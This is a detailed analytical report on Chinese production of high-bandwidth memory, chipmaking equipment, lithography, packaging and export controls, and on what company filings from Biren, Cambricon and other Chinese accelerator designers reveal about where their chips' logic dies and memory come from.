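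The number of wafers is harder to check than the yield. The May ET News report said that CXMT was converting about 20% of its DRAM output to HBM. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to reach 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and 20% of that would be 70,000, more than twice their HBM figure of 30,000. Their figure fits better with HBM's tiny share of CXMT's sales, and the 20% may describe a plan for later years.

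### Comparison with SemiAnalysis's 2 million stacks

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. The lower number is 2 million divided by eight stacks per chip, which ignores packaging losses and assumes that Huawei gets every stack. With Epoch AI's figures of a 75% share for Huawei and an 80% packaging yield, 2 million stacks would be enough for only 150,000 910Cs.

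How this forecast compares with Epoch AI's depends on the capacity of the stacks. If they hold 16 GB each, as in the 910C, the total is 32 million GB, close to the 33.9 million GB from CXMT in Epoch AI's model. If they hold 24 GB each, the total is 48 million GB, and CXMT alone could supply memory for 300,000 950DTs after the same two deductions.

The two forecasts are not independent, because the wafer figures in Epoch AI's model also come from SemiAnalysis. If SemiAnalysis has misjudged how fast CXMT is converting its factories, both forecasts are wrong in the same direction.

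### What the autumn reports mean for both forecasts

Downing's report that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume by 25 November is hard to reconcile with either forecast. In Epoch AI's model, Chinese factories would have to supply about 1.5 million stacks for the year's chips, an average of almost 130,000 a month, which most people would call volume production.

The forecasts could still be right if "volume" means more than the 106,000 wafers in the model. Those wafers are only about 3% of what CXMT processes in a year, so a journalist comparing HBM with the rest of CXMT's output, or with SK Hynix's, might reasonably not call that volume. CXMT or XMC could also be making unreported custom stacks for Huawei, which would explain how Huawei could ship HBM with no named supplier.

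Timing is a more serious problem for the estimate of 240,000. If CXMT started limited production of HBM3E in November or December, those stacks will go into chips finished in 2027, given a five-month lag. Apart from any contribution by XMC, the 950DTs made in 2026 would have to rely on wafers that CXMT started by July. In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT couldn't yet make even 8-high HBM3 reliably, and standard HBM3 is too slow for the 950DT anyway. The estimate therefore depends on a custom product whose manufacturer and output are unknown.

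In the model, CXMT expands so quickly in 2026 that a delay of a few months would make a large difference. The table shows the effect of delaying the whole increase in wafers while keeping everything else unchanged.

| Delay to CXMT's increase in HBM wafers | 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 240,000 |
| Three months | about 140,000 |
| Six months | about 80,000 |

Given the autumn reports, 240,000 chips looks like a high estimate, and around 100,000 seems at least as likely. Using the lower figure would cut Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million Huawei chips by roughly 140,000, or about 9%. According to a November report that Stan summarised, Huawei told some customers to find their own memory for the 960DT, which also suggests that it doesn't expect ample Chinese supply soon.

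### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Chinese HBM output should grow a great deal in 2027, even if it is lower than expected in 2026. In the model, the 2027 chips come from more than three times as many wafers as the 2026 chips, and CXMT has money to spend. It raised 57.9 billion yuan when it listed its shares in July, according to The Investor, nearly twice the 29.5 billion in its earlier spending plan. But Neil Shah of the market research firm Counterpoint told the site that the company's HBM was still "unproven at scale".

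The number of accelerators will grow more slowly than the amount of memory, because Huawei's next chips need more memory each. At a 25% yield, the 726,000 wafers for 2028 would supply enough HBM for about 480,000 Ascend 960s with the planned 288 GB each. On Huawei's roadmap, the 960 has twice the computing power of the 950, or about that of one H100, so this would be roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects just under a million H100-equivalents from Chinese HBM that year. If every chip has the full 288 GB, reaching that number would require CXMT's yield to double to about 50%, which is still well below SK Hynix's current level.

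For 2030, Epoch AI considers an optimistic case in which Chinese factories process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. That is about 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, compared with the nearly 100 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. The range is very rough because Huawei has not published specifications for the chip it would be making by then.

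## Foreign machines, materials, packaging and software in Chinese chipmaking

An accelerator with a logic die from SMIC in Shanghai and memory from CXMT in Hefei could pass the component test, which depends only on where the critical parts came from. Both companies use foreign machines, and SMIC needs at least one chemical that comes almost entirely from abroad. These inputs matter for the continuity test, which depends on whether production could continue after all foreign supply stopped.

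### How much of the equipment is Chinese

Factories in China bought $49.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, about 37% of the world total, according to *国产化率四年翻倍* (2026), an article by the Chinese trade site 芯智讯. Chinese toolmakers received 21% of the money spent on wafer-processing machines that year, up from 10% in 2021, according to the research firm MIR, which the article cites.

A higher figure of 35% also circulates. 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, traces it to 집미망, a Chinese semiconductor research firm, which put Chinese machines at about 23% of spending in 2025 but 35% of installed machines. If both figures cover the same purchases, the average foreign machine cost 1.8 times as much as the average Chinese one, which would explain the gap.

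The meaning of "installed" is less clear. 이 takes it to mean every machine already in the factories. But the share was only about 25% a year earlier (Wang, 2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*), and the Chinese share of the whole stock could hardly rise that fast. If factories added a fifth to their stock in 2025 and scrapped nothing, 85% of the new machines would have to be Chinese. The 35% more likely describes machines installed during the year, in which case the Chinese share of all machines in use is lower.

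*Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) has some of the best figures for individual types of machine, but they are shares of the world market. China buys about 37% of the world's equipment, so a Chinese toolmaker that sells only at home has a domestic share roughly 2.7 times its world share. If Chinese toolmakers sold only at home, they would have about 26% of the Chinese market for deposition machines and 0.5% for lithography.

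Chinese suppliers provide less than 1% of the photoresist that SMIC's most advanced scanners need, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

| Input | Main foreign suppliers | Nearest Chinese suppliers | Latest Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | SMEE, Aishengna | 0.2% of world sales, 2025 |
| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | AMEC, Naura | 37% of spending in China, 2025 |
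| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Naura | 9.8% of world sales, 2025 |
| Cleaning | SCREEN | ACM Research Shanghai | 30% of spending in China, 2025 |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA | Skyverse | under 25% in China, early 2026 |
| Photoresist for immersion scanners | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Nata Opto-electronic | under 1%, 2026 |
| Substrate film | Ajinomoto | Wazam | no reliable figure |
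| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence | Empyrean, Huawei's own tools | no reliable figure |
| Licensed processor designs | Arm | Huawei's own cores | no reliable figure |

China has made the most progress in etching. The Chinese share of spending was only 10% in 2021. But American toolmakers still sell a great deal in China. According to quarterly results quoted by 芯智讯, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA had combined revenue of about $4.9 billion there in one quarter of early 2026. That equals about 45% of the $11 billion that factories in China spent on equipment in the first quarter. This figure somewhat overstates the three companies' share, because their revenue includes servicing and spare parts, and some of their customers are foreign-owned factories.

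### SMIC's scanners

Lithography machines, or scanners, print patterns on wafers coated with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. The type that matters most to China uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with water between the lens and the wafer so that it can print finer lines. The Dutch company ASML has 98.7% of the market for these immersion machines, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Immersion machines can print a 28 nm process in a single exposure, and factories can reach 7 nm by repeated patterning.

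A factory splits a printed line in two by coating its sides with a thin film and then etching the line away, which leaves two narrower lines of film. Ahmad and Wagner infer from the spacing of the wires that SMIC splits the lines twice for the lowest wiring layer of its N+3 process and once for the two layers above. Each split takes more deposition and etching, so SMIC partly makes up for its lack of an EUV scanner with machines that Chinese companies are better at making. The extra steps also cause more alignment errors and raise costs. Ahmad and Wagner expect a future N+4 process to need two splits in more layers.

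Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the NXT:1980, an older ASML scanner, can make 7 nm-class logic, and that the rules allowed it into China, even into some SMIC plants. The Dutch government has required a licence for immersion machines since September 2024, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*.

Chinese companies bought many foreign chipmaking machines while they could. Tom's Hardware reported that China bought 41% of the machines ASML sold in 2024 and 33% in 2025.

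### China's own scanners

In late July 2026, The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion scanners, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. Reuters then named the company as Shanghai Aishengna in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), carried by The Straits Times. Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has taken in teams from SMEE, China's established scanner maker, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. Its planned customers include SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

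A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and that the 28 nm programme had moved into testing at chip factories. ASML makes about 130 immersion machines a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

Corporate records show that Aishengna exists and belongs to the state. The production figures come from unnamed sources, and the company has no website and did not reply to Reuters. Even Reuters's source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts said that having a handful of scanners is a long way from having machines that can print thousands of wafers quickly, reliably and in alignment. A scanner being tested at 28 nm in July can't have made the logic dies in 2026's Ascend chips.

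Forecasts of when such machines will matter vary a lot:

- The investment bank UBS expects high-volume manufacturing of Chinese immersion scanners in two to five years, according to The Next Web.
- AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from June 2026, suggests the mid-2030s for commercial scale.
- The headline of James's article gives 2038 for the first viable Chinese scanner capable of 7 nm.

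The forecasts differ partly because they predict different things. A scanner that works at 28 nm may not align its patterns well enough for 7 nm. The July reports make the mid-2030s look somewhat late, but five machines are too few to refute a forecast about commercial scale.

Chinese EUV machines are further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype that was still years from production. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes it as three to five years from mass production. Commercial machines use sources of hundreds of watts, and the source is only one part of a scanner. UBS expects no viable Chinese alternative to foreign EUV machines within a decade.

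Chinese machines may also contain foreign parts. SMEE says that more than 90% of the key components in its wafer-printing systems are domestic, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Langdao Silex gives the same percentage for its light source. A machine with that share of domestic components could still depend heavily on foreign suppliers if the remaining components include the lens or the laser.

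### Tools for stacking and packaging

Chinese packaging companies are strong. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience assembling other companies' chips, but they buy many of their machines abroad. Dohmen and Feldgoise found that Chinese toolmakers lost world market share in every major category of assembly, test and packaging equipment in 2025. MIR's figures are more favourable and show Chinese toolmakers' share of spending on such equipment in China rising from 19% in 2021 to 36% in 2025. The findings may both be right, because the first covers the world market in 2025 and the second covers China since 2021.

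Epoch AI lists the tools needed to stack chips by hybrid bonding and whether export controls cover them. Hybrid bonding joins copper pads on two dies directly, without solder. Huawei plans to use it to stack logic dies, but not in the Ascend line until 2030. Many of the steps are the same for HBM.

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Export-controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching through-silicon vias | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's tools are, Tokyo Electron's are not |
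| Filling the vias with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Grinding wafers thin | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | Limited restrictions |
| Cutting wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic and others | No |
| Gluing wafers to carriers and aligning them | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group and others | No |
| Bonding wafer to wafer | EV Group | No |
| Bonding dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
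| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

The controls therefore concentrate on the vias. Epoch AI argues that China can make a two-layer logic stack with uncontrolled tools, and that the controls start to limit yield and stacks of three or more layers. The claim about three or more layers fits the table better than the claim about yield, because the inspection tools that help most with yield are uncontrolled. The controls affect HBM makers from the start, because every HBM stack needs vias.

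Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that CXMT could still get leading via-making equipment from Japanese suppliers. They also said that CXMT did not need the restricted bonding machines from the South Korean company Hanmi, because it could run older ones more slowly at little extra cost. Hanmi's machines, which are not on Epoch AI's list, join dies with heat and pressure, the way most HBM is made today.

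A "No" in the table describes only the tool. Huawei and SwaySure are on the Entity List, so they still need a licence for uncontrolled tools that fall under US jurisdiction. CXMT was not on the list in September 2025.

Chinese companies appear to be buying foreign hybrid bonders. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker of die-to-wafer hybrid bonders, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, though Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal. Chinese substitutes are also appearing. Naura showed a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and Hwatsing makes machines that polish wafers flat before bonding.

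The package needs foreign material too. Ahmad and Wagner found that the substrate in the Kirin 9030 Pro phone chip is built with Ajinomoto film, which insulates the copper wires from each other. The Japanese food company Ajinomoto supplies nearly all of this film worldwide. An accelerator has a much larger substrate, so it probably depends on the same film or a close copy, though no published Ascend teardown confirms this.

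### Design software and licensed designs

Engineers need electronic design automation software to lay out a chip with billions of transistors, and most of it comes from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence. The US restricted such software for advanced chips in 2022. In 2025 it imposed much broader limits, then lifted them within two months as part of a trade deal. Lifting them did not help Huawei, which is still cut off because it is on the US Entity List.

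Huawei has shipped several generations of phone chips without access to Western design tools, which is good evidence that its own tools are adequate, though they may be less flexible. Designers on TSMC's N6 process commonly use two sets of standard cells, but Ahmad and Wagner found only one in the Kirin 9030, and they think this is partly because Chinese design software is limited. Peking University researchers have announced a prototype tool for Huawei's stacked logic, but it is far from replacing everything that Synopsys and Cadence sell.

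Licensed processor designs matter less for the Ascend. Huawei designed both its AI cores and its general-purpose TaiShan cores itself, although the TaiShan cores use the instruction set of the British company Arm. SMIC could still make a finished design if a licence were withdrawn, and losing access to software would mainly hurt the next chip.

### Machines wear out, chemicals run out

A scanner already installed in China keeps working after its maker stops selling there, but it needs spare parts and skilled engineers. *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, argues that servicing matters more than new sales because chipmaking tools degrade rapidly without maintenance. In July 2026 the US Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would ban both the sale and the servicing of DUV machines in China.

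"Rapidly" may be too strong. American toolmakers have had to limit their support for advanced Chinese factories since October 2022, and SMIC has introduced N+2 and N+3 chips since then. A factory can also strip some machines for parts to keep the others running, so it would decline slowly rather than stop suddenly. But ASML's scanners are harder to maintain than most machines, and SMIC has never had to manage without any Dutch servicing.

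Chipmakers cannot stockpile a five-year supply of photoresist, because it typically spoils within about a year, even when refrigerated. The volume would be easy to store, since each coat on a wafer takes only a few millilitres.

Suppose a factory has six months of usable photoresist and enough spare parts to keep all its scanners running for a year, after which 5% of the remaining scanners fail each month. These numbers are invented. If all foreign supply stopped, the factory would run normally for six months and then stop. If a Chinese supplier could replace the photoresist, the factory would run normally for a year, but output would fall to 54% of its current level by the end of the second year and below half soon after. The factory would therefore still fail a continuity test that required half its current output for three years.

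Machine stockpiles lengthen the first phase. According to Patel and colleagues, Japanese and Dutch controls often come six months after American ones or not at all, which gives Chinese companies time to order years' worth of equipment. CXMT did this in 2024 because it expected to be put on the Entity List. New machines in storage can replace worn ones or supply parts for them, but they can't make up for a shortage of chemicals.

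Dependence on foreign machines and dependence on foreign photoresist also require different evidence. For machines, the relevant facts are how many spare parts a factory holds and who repairs its scanners. For photoresist, the main question is whether a Chinese product has passed the factory's tests, because SMIC would have to adjust its process to a new photoresist and might lose yield while doing so.

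### The reported 50% rule

China's government wants the country's chipmakers to buy Chinese machines even when foreign ones are available. On 30 December 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people, that chipmakers adding capacity must use at least 50% domestic equipment (carried by Daily Sabah as *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers*, 2025). The government has not published the rule. Companies seeking approval to build or expand a plant must use their procurement tenders to show that they comply. The authorities would prefer a higher share and eventually want 100%, according to Asianet Newsable.

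The rule is weakest for the production lines that make accelerators. Infrastructure Brief says officials normally reject applications with less than 50% Chinese equipment but allow more leeway for advanced lines, where Chinese tools are scarce. Tom's Hardware's *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools* makes the same point and adds that China can't make enough lithography machines. Officials could therefore approve a new line for Ascend dies with well under half its equipment from China.

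How officials count also matters, because a target of "half domestic" is much easier to meet by number of machines than by value. If half of a plant's machines are Chinese and foreign ones cost 1.8 times as much on average, only 36% of the plant's spending on machines goes to Chinese toolmakers.

Chinese toolmakers are growing under this policy. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, reports that nine of the ten listed companies raised their revenue by 13.9% to 49.1% in the first half of 2026, though gross margins mostly did not rise. The storage-chip maker YMTC is aiming for 70% domestic tools but still depends on foreign ones for its advanced products, Li (2026) reported in November in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*. That month the industry adopted its first quality standard for chipmaking equipment, drafted under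 Naura's leadership, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Chipmaking Equipment Quality Standard to Boost Industry Competitiveness*.

### Should foreign machines count?

On a strict view, no chip made with a Dutch lithography scanner is fully domestic, because a Chinese company that owns both the design and the factory could still lose much of its output if the Dutch government refused a licence or stopped ASML from sending engineers.

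The usual reply is that no country's chips would then qualify as domestic. TSMC also prints Nvidia's dies on ASML scanners. AI Futures Project counts 5,100 suppliers to ASML, and a commentator in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, points out that key parts of ASML's most advanced machines are tied to US-controlled technology. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that even the United States can match China's scale only by pooling production with its allies.

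No chip can qualify as domestic under the strict view, which is a good reason not to use it as a label of origin. Buyers and customs officers need to tell a die made by SMIC from one made by TSMC, and the strict view counts neither as domestic.

The reply is much weaker when the question is security of supply. TSMC and SMIC both need ASML's machines, but only SMIC's purchases are subject to export controls, which could force ASML to stop supplying it. Any assessment of a seller's claim that a chip is safe from sanctions therefore has to consider the machines used to make it.

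A middle position is to ignore machines that a factory already owns and count only what it must keep importing. This has the advantage of reflecting how soon a cutoff would hurt. By that standard, the biggest problem for a logic die made by SMIC in 2026 is probably the Japanese photoresist, not the Dutch scanner.

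## Reading company filings to trace the parts of other Chinese accelerators

Huawei isn't listed on a stock exchange, so it can keep most of its purchasing private, but several of its rivals are listed and can't. Moore Threads and MetaX listed in Shanghai in December 2025, and Biren in Hong Kong a few weeks later. Cambricon and Hygon had listed earlier. All five design accelerators and pay other companies to make them, and their filings give some evidence of where the parts come from without anyone having to open a chip.

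A company has to publish a prospectus before it sells shares, and regular accounts afterwards. Investors and regulators can punish false statements, so a precise claim in a prospectus is better evidence than the same claim at a product launch.

### What to look for

A prospectus often lists the company's five largest suppliers for each recent year, with the type of goods, the amount spent and the year the relationship began. If the list changes soon after a restriction, the company probably changed factories, even if the suppliers' names are hidden. The list doesn't show where the suppliers got their goods.

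Accounts divide inventory into raw materials, work in progress and finished goods. A chip designer's raw materials are mostly wafers and other parts that still need packaging. A stockpile of foreign dies or memory would normally appear as a large raw materials balance that stays on the books for a long time, and some filings show how long inventory has been held. Inventory is valued at cost, so the balance also grows when prices rise.

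Prepayments are sums paid for goods that have not arrived. They can mean that a chip designer has reserved factory capacity, or that a supplier is holding parts for the designer.

Risk factors are the least reliable part of a filing, because lawyers include every danger they can think of. General warnings about trade tensions are of little use, but a dated event with a sum of money attached is much more useful, as is a warning that was not in the previous year's filing.

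### How companies hide names

Many Chinese chip companies replace the names of their business partners with code letters. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, studied MaxOne Semiconductor, which makes equipment for testing chips before packaging. For three years, more than a third of MaxOne's sales went to a customer that its prospectus calls only "Company B". Kharon concluded that Company B was probably HiSilicon, Huawei's design arm. MaxOne's old job adverts named HiSilicon as a user of its products, a Huawei fund had invested in the company, and a senior Huawei employee had joined its board. MaxOne did not respond to Kharon's questions.

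Kharon found the same pattern at six companies. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Kharon that the most obvious reason is fear of being put on the US Entity List for working with Huawei. He added that Chinese state agencies may also require some secrecy.

Kharon's cases involve hidden customers, but the same methods work for hidden suppliers. If the supplier is listed too, one can also compare its accounts with the designer's. A designer that spent 162.5 million yuan with "Supplier I" should appear in that supplier's filings as a customer with purchases of about that amount, though tax and timing can make the figures differ.

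### Biren's suppliers before and after its listing

Biren's filings are detailed enough to follow a change of suppliers. Its first well-known accelerator, the BR100 of 2022, had more than 77 billion transistors. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that TSMC made the chip on a 7 nm process and that its design used TSMC's packaging technology. On 17 October 2023 the US government put Biren on the Entity List, which stopped it from using TSMC, according to The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO*.

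Biren's December 2025 prospectus lists the purchases that the restriction affected, including chip fabrication and packaging, substrates, HBM, design software and some design services. Biren spent 323.8 million yuan on affected goods and services in 2022 and 170.7 million in 2023, about half and a third of its total purchases in those years. It says it has bought none since the listing.

Biren says it replaced everything essential with Chinese suppliers or its own work. It hired five suppliers for fabrication and packaging and three for memory, substrates and similar materials. It admits that the new factories were considered less capable than the old ones and estimates that they cost about 10% more. It also split its designs into smaller dies and found ways to use more of the partly defective dies. A designer would make these changes when moving to a factory with lower yields, so the changes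 support Biren's account.

The supplier list supports it too. "Supplier A", a chip design company that provided raw materials and design services, was Biren's largest supplier in 2022 and 2023 but is missing from the top five in 2024. It may have ordered wafers from TSMC on Biren's behalf, since design companies often do this for their customers. Three new names appeared in 2024. Supplier J provides design services, and the other two provide manufacturing and materials:

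- Supplier I provides "contract production and services". Biren paid it 162.5 million yuan in 2024 and 132.4 million in the first half of 2025.
- Supplier K provides raw materials. Biren paid it 28.1 million yuan in 2024 and 308.1 million in the first half of 2025.

The descriptions also became vaguer. Biren describes Supplier A as a specialist in chips for high-performance computing, but Supplier I only as a provider of "technology services" and Supplier K as a company in "computer technology development". Neither of the last two sounds like a chip factory or a memory maker. Supplier K could be a trading company that resells wafers or memory, in which case the label "Chinese supplier" would not indicate where the goods were made.

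Biren's replacement suppliers have also certified that their goods fall outside US export rules. For logic dies, this is hard to reconcile with US policy, which presumes that every integrated circuit comes from a plant with at least some American equipment. Biren's American lawyers concluded that its dealings with chip factories comply with the rules. Even if the certificates are accurate, they are weak evidence of where the goods were made, because they concern US jurisdiction.

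### Did Biren stockpile foreign parts?

The table gives Biren's inventory and prepayments in millions of yuan. The last figure comes from Biren Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) and the others from the prospectus.

| | End of 2022 | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | June 2025 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | 22.7 | 21.1 | 68.9 | 328.6 | |
| Work in progress | 14.2 | 109.4 | 39.7 | 237.7 | |
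| Finished goods | 2.4 | 43.0 | 46.8 | 36.9 | |
| Total inventory after write-downs | 39.3 | 173.5 | 152.9 | 599.8 | 948.6 |
| Prepayments | 180.2 | 75.4 | 278.7 | 505.2 | |

Biren does not appear to have stockpiled parts before the listing. Its inventory more than quadrupled in 2023, but most of the growth was in chips that were already in production, and raw materials fell slightly. Its spending on the affected goods and services also slowed, from about 27 million yuan a month in 2022 to about 18 million a month in 2023 before the listing. A company rushing to beat a restriction would have spent more. Biren also lost money it had paid in advance, because some suppliers could no longer deliver. This was part of a special loss of 108.7 million yuan that it recorded in 2023.

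Biren had enough foreign parts to keep selling for a while. Its inventory at the end of 2023 had cost 173.5 million yuan, more than the 157.6 million yuan cost of everything it sold in 2024. Most of that inventory probably came from the old suppliers, since Biren had been on the Entity List for only ten weeks and its relationship with Supplier I began in 2024. The chips it sold in 2024 could therefore have had mostly TSMC dies, and the Entity List restrictions don't stop a company from using goods it already owns.

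By 2025 this inventory was almost gone. According to the age breakdown, only 6.2 million yuan of Biren's inventory at the end of 2024 was more than a year old. That is about 1% of its cost of sales in 2025, so nearly all the parts in the chips it sold that year must have arrived after the restriction. This assumes Biren counts age from the date of purchase. If it restarts the count when a wafer becomes a finished chip, some older dies could be counted in the newer categories.

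The much larger rise in 2025 is harder to interpret. Biren attributes the inventory to growing demand and "supply chain resilience", and says the build-up in the first half of the year was for the launch of its BR166 chip. Biren had sold or used 68% of the June inventory by the end of October, so most of that stock was not a long-term reserve. The inventory at the end of 2025 would last two years at that year's rate of sales, but only about eight months if sales tripled again.

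The figures also help show whether Biren joined the rush to buy Korean HBM in December 2024. Chinese companies that were not on the US Entity List could still buy it legally, but Biren could not, because its listing already covered HBM. Its raw materials at the end of that month were worth about $9.6 million. Even if they were all memory at $15 per GB, they would amount to 40,000 stacks of 16 GB, or 0.3% of the 13 million stacks that Chinese buyers are thought to have acquired.

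But inventory figures can't rule out a stockpile that someone else holds. Biren's prepayments nearly quadrupled in 2024, and Supplier K's deliveries jumped in the following six months. This pattern would fit a supplier that bought memory before the deadline and delivered it later, but it would also fit a Chinese factory that wanted payment before starting on the wafers. Biren also says its manufacturers are responsible for buying the raw materials they use, so a packaging company could own the memory until the chip is finished.

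### Where Biren gets its memory

Biren says its replacement suppliers include Chinese memory companies and Chinese HBM manufacturers. This is surprising, because no Chinese company had been reported to be making HBM in volume as of late November 2026.

The claim may still be true because Biren is small. Its revenue in 2025 was about 1.03 billion yuan, or $144 million. If it sold its chips for $10,000 each and each chip used four stacks, it would have needed fewer than 60,000 stacks. Both the price and the number of stacks per chip are invented. A small Chinese production line for an older generation of HBM could supply that many stacks. The main alternative is that a Chinese company resold Korean memory to Biren, and Biren's filings don't show which happened.

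The annual report describes Biren's mission as developing a homegrown chip that is designed, manufactured and deployed in China. A chip designed in China passes the designer test. If "manufactured" covers the logic die, which would fit the evidence from 2025, the chip also passes the wafer test. Whether it passes the component test depends on where the memory comes from, which the mission statement doesn't mention.

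### What is known about the other designers

TechNode's *Chinese GPU unicorn Moore Threads files for IPO in China* (2024) reports that Moore Threads was added to the Entity List at the same time as Biren. Global Neighbours' *Chinese Chipmaker Moore Threads Gets Fast Track Approval to $1.1 Billion IPO*, a repost of a Caixin report, says the entity listing cut the company off from TSMC for high-performance chips. Moore Threads acknowledged in its prospectus that US restrictions had forced it to find domestic substitutes but did not name its current foundry, according to The Bamboo Works' *Moore Threads files for IPO*. SMIC is the obvious candidate, but only by elimination, which is weaker evidence than a supplier list.

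The best evidence of who makes Cambricon's logic dies is press reports that name SMIC. Cambricon's accounts also give some information about its purchasing. An investor article on Webull reports that the company's advance payments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times as high as a year earlier, while its operating cash flow fell by about two-thirds. TrendForce, citing the Chinese newspaper China Fund News, reports that Cambricon bought more raw materials in the second quarter to build a strategic inventory as costs rose.

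This doesn't show that Cambricon is hoarding foreign memory. ByteDance, reportedly its largest customer, has pre-ordered 200,000 chips, which would require large purchases wherever the parts came from. Higher memory prices would also raise its spending even if it bought no more parts. Inventory protects a company against sanctions, but it is also a commercial risk. Caixin Global's *China's AI Chipmakers Are Turning Self-Reliance Into Sales* (2026) describes inventories growing sharply at Cambricon and two other Chinese designers, and warns of severe write-downs if demand slows or new products arrive faster.

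MetaX began volume sales of its C600 in 2026. It presented this as progress in controlling its own supply chain, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). MetaX didn't identify a factory or a memory maker in the statement, so it is poor evidence for any of the tests. A designer that is not on the Entity List can still legally use TSMC for less powerful chips, so an unnamed foundry may not be SMIC.

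T-Head and Kunlun are harder to trace because they belong to Alibaba and Baidu, whose group accounts combine chip purchases with much else.

Two chip designers, T-Head and Cambricon, have reportedly received samples of CXMT's HBM3E, though neither has confirmed it. Tom's Hardware reports that they could use the memory in commercial products in 2027 if the tests go well. The samples therefore don't show what memory their current chips contain.

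In the next table, a blank cell means these filings and reports don't give a reliable answer. A blank row is not evidence that a company's parts are foreign or Chinese.

| Designer | Logic dies before its restriction | Logic dies after | Memory | Company's account of replacing foreign supply | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biren | TSMC, 7 nm | Unnamed Chinese foundries | HBM, from Chinese suppliers since the restriction by its own account | Replaced all essential items, with chip manufacturing about 10% dearer | Good for the change of foundry, weak for the origin of the memory |
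| Cambricon | | SMIC | Reportedly testing CXMT's HBM3E for future chips | | Fair for the foundry, weak for the memory |
| Moore Threads | TSMC | | | Had to find domestic substitutes | Fair for the earlier foundry |
| MetaX | | | | Presents the C600 as progress towards supply-chain control | Weak |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | | | Reportedly testing CXMT's HBM3E for future chips | | Weak |
| Hygon | | | | | |
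| Kunlun (Baidu) | | | | | |

### Designs that avoid HBM

A designer that can't get HBM can use graphics memory, the type found on gaming cards. These memory chips sit on the circuit board around the processor, so the designer doesn't need an interposer or stacked memory.

Graphics memory has less bandwidth than HBM. A chip of GDDR6, a common type, has 32 data wires that typically carry 16 gigabits per second each, or 64 GB/s in total. Sixteen chips provide about 1 TB/s. A single HBM3E stack can reach 1.23 TB/s, so an accelerator with four stacks has nearly five times the bandwidth of the sixteen graphics chips and can generate text almost five times as fast when serving one user. The newer GDDR7 narrows the gap, and the Nvidia workstation card that uses it has 1.6 TB/s.

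Graphics memory is also well outside the HBM rule. A packaged GDDR6 chip covers about 168 mm² and has a bandwidth density of 0.4 GB/s per mm², compared with the limit of 2. An unlisted Chinese company therefore doesn't need a licence under that rule to buy it from abroad. But the main makers are the same three companies that dominate HBM, so an accelerator with graphics memory can still fail the component test.

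Another approach is to bond memory directly above or below the processor. DFSX, a Chinese chip company, says its DF1000 accelerator does this with a 14 nm logic die and an entirely domestic supply chain, according to Mujtaba's *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* (2026). DFSX advertises up to 6.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with 4 TB/s for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, and 520 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If that second figure is accurate, the chip would score 8,320 under the US formula, slightly higher than the Ascend 950, which would be impressive for such an old process.

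Bonded memory gains bandwidth because thousands of very short connections can run across the whole face of the die. Its main drawback is limited capacity. At the density of CXMT's ordinary memory, one layer covering an 800 mm² processor would hold about 30 GB, while the 950DT has at least 96 GB. More layers would add capacity but make the chip harder to build and cool. Bonding whole wafers together also lowers yield, as it does in Huawei's five-layer memory design. If 80% of the memory dies and 60% of the logic dies work, only 48% of the bonded pairs will work.

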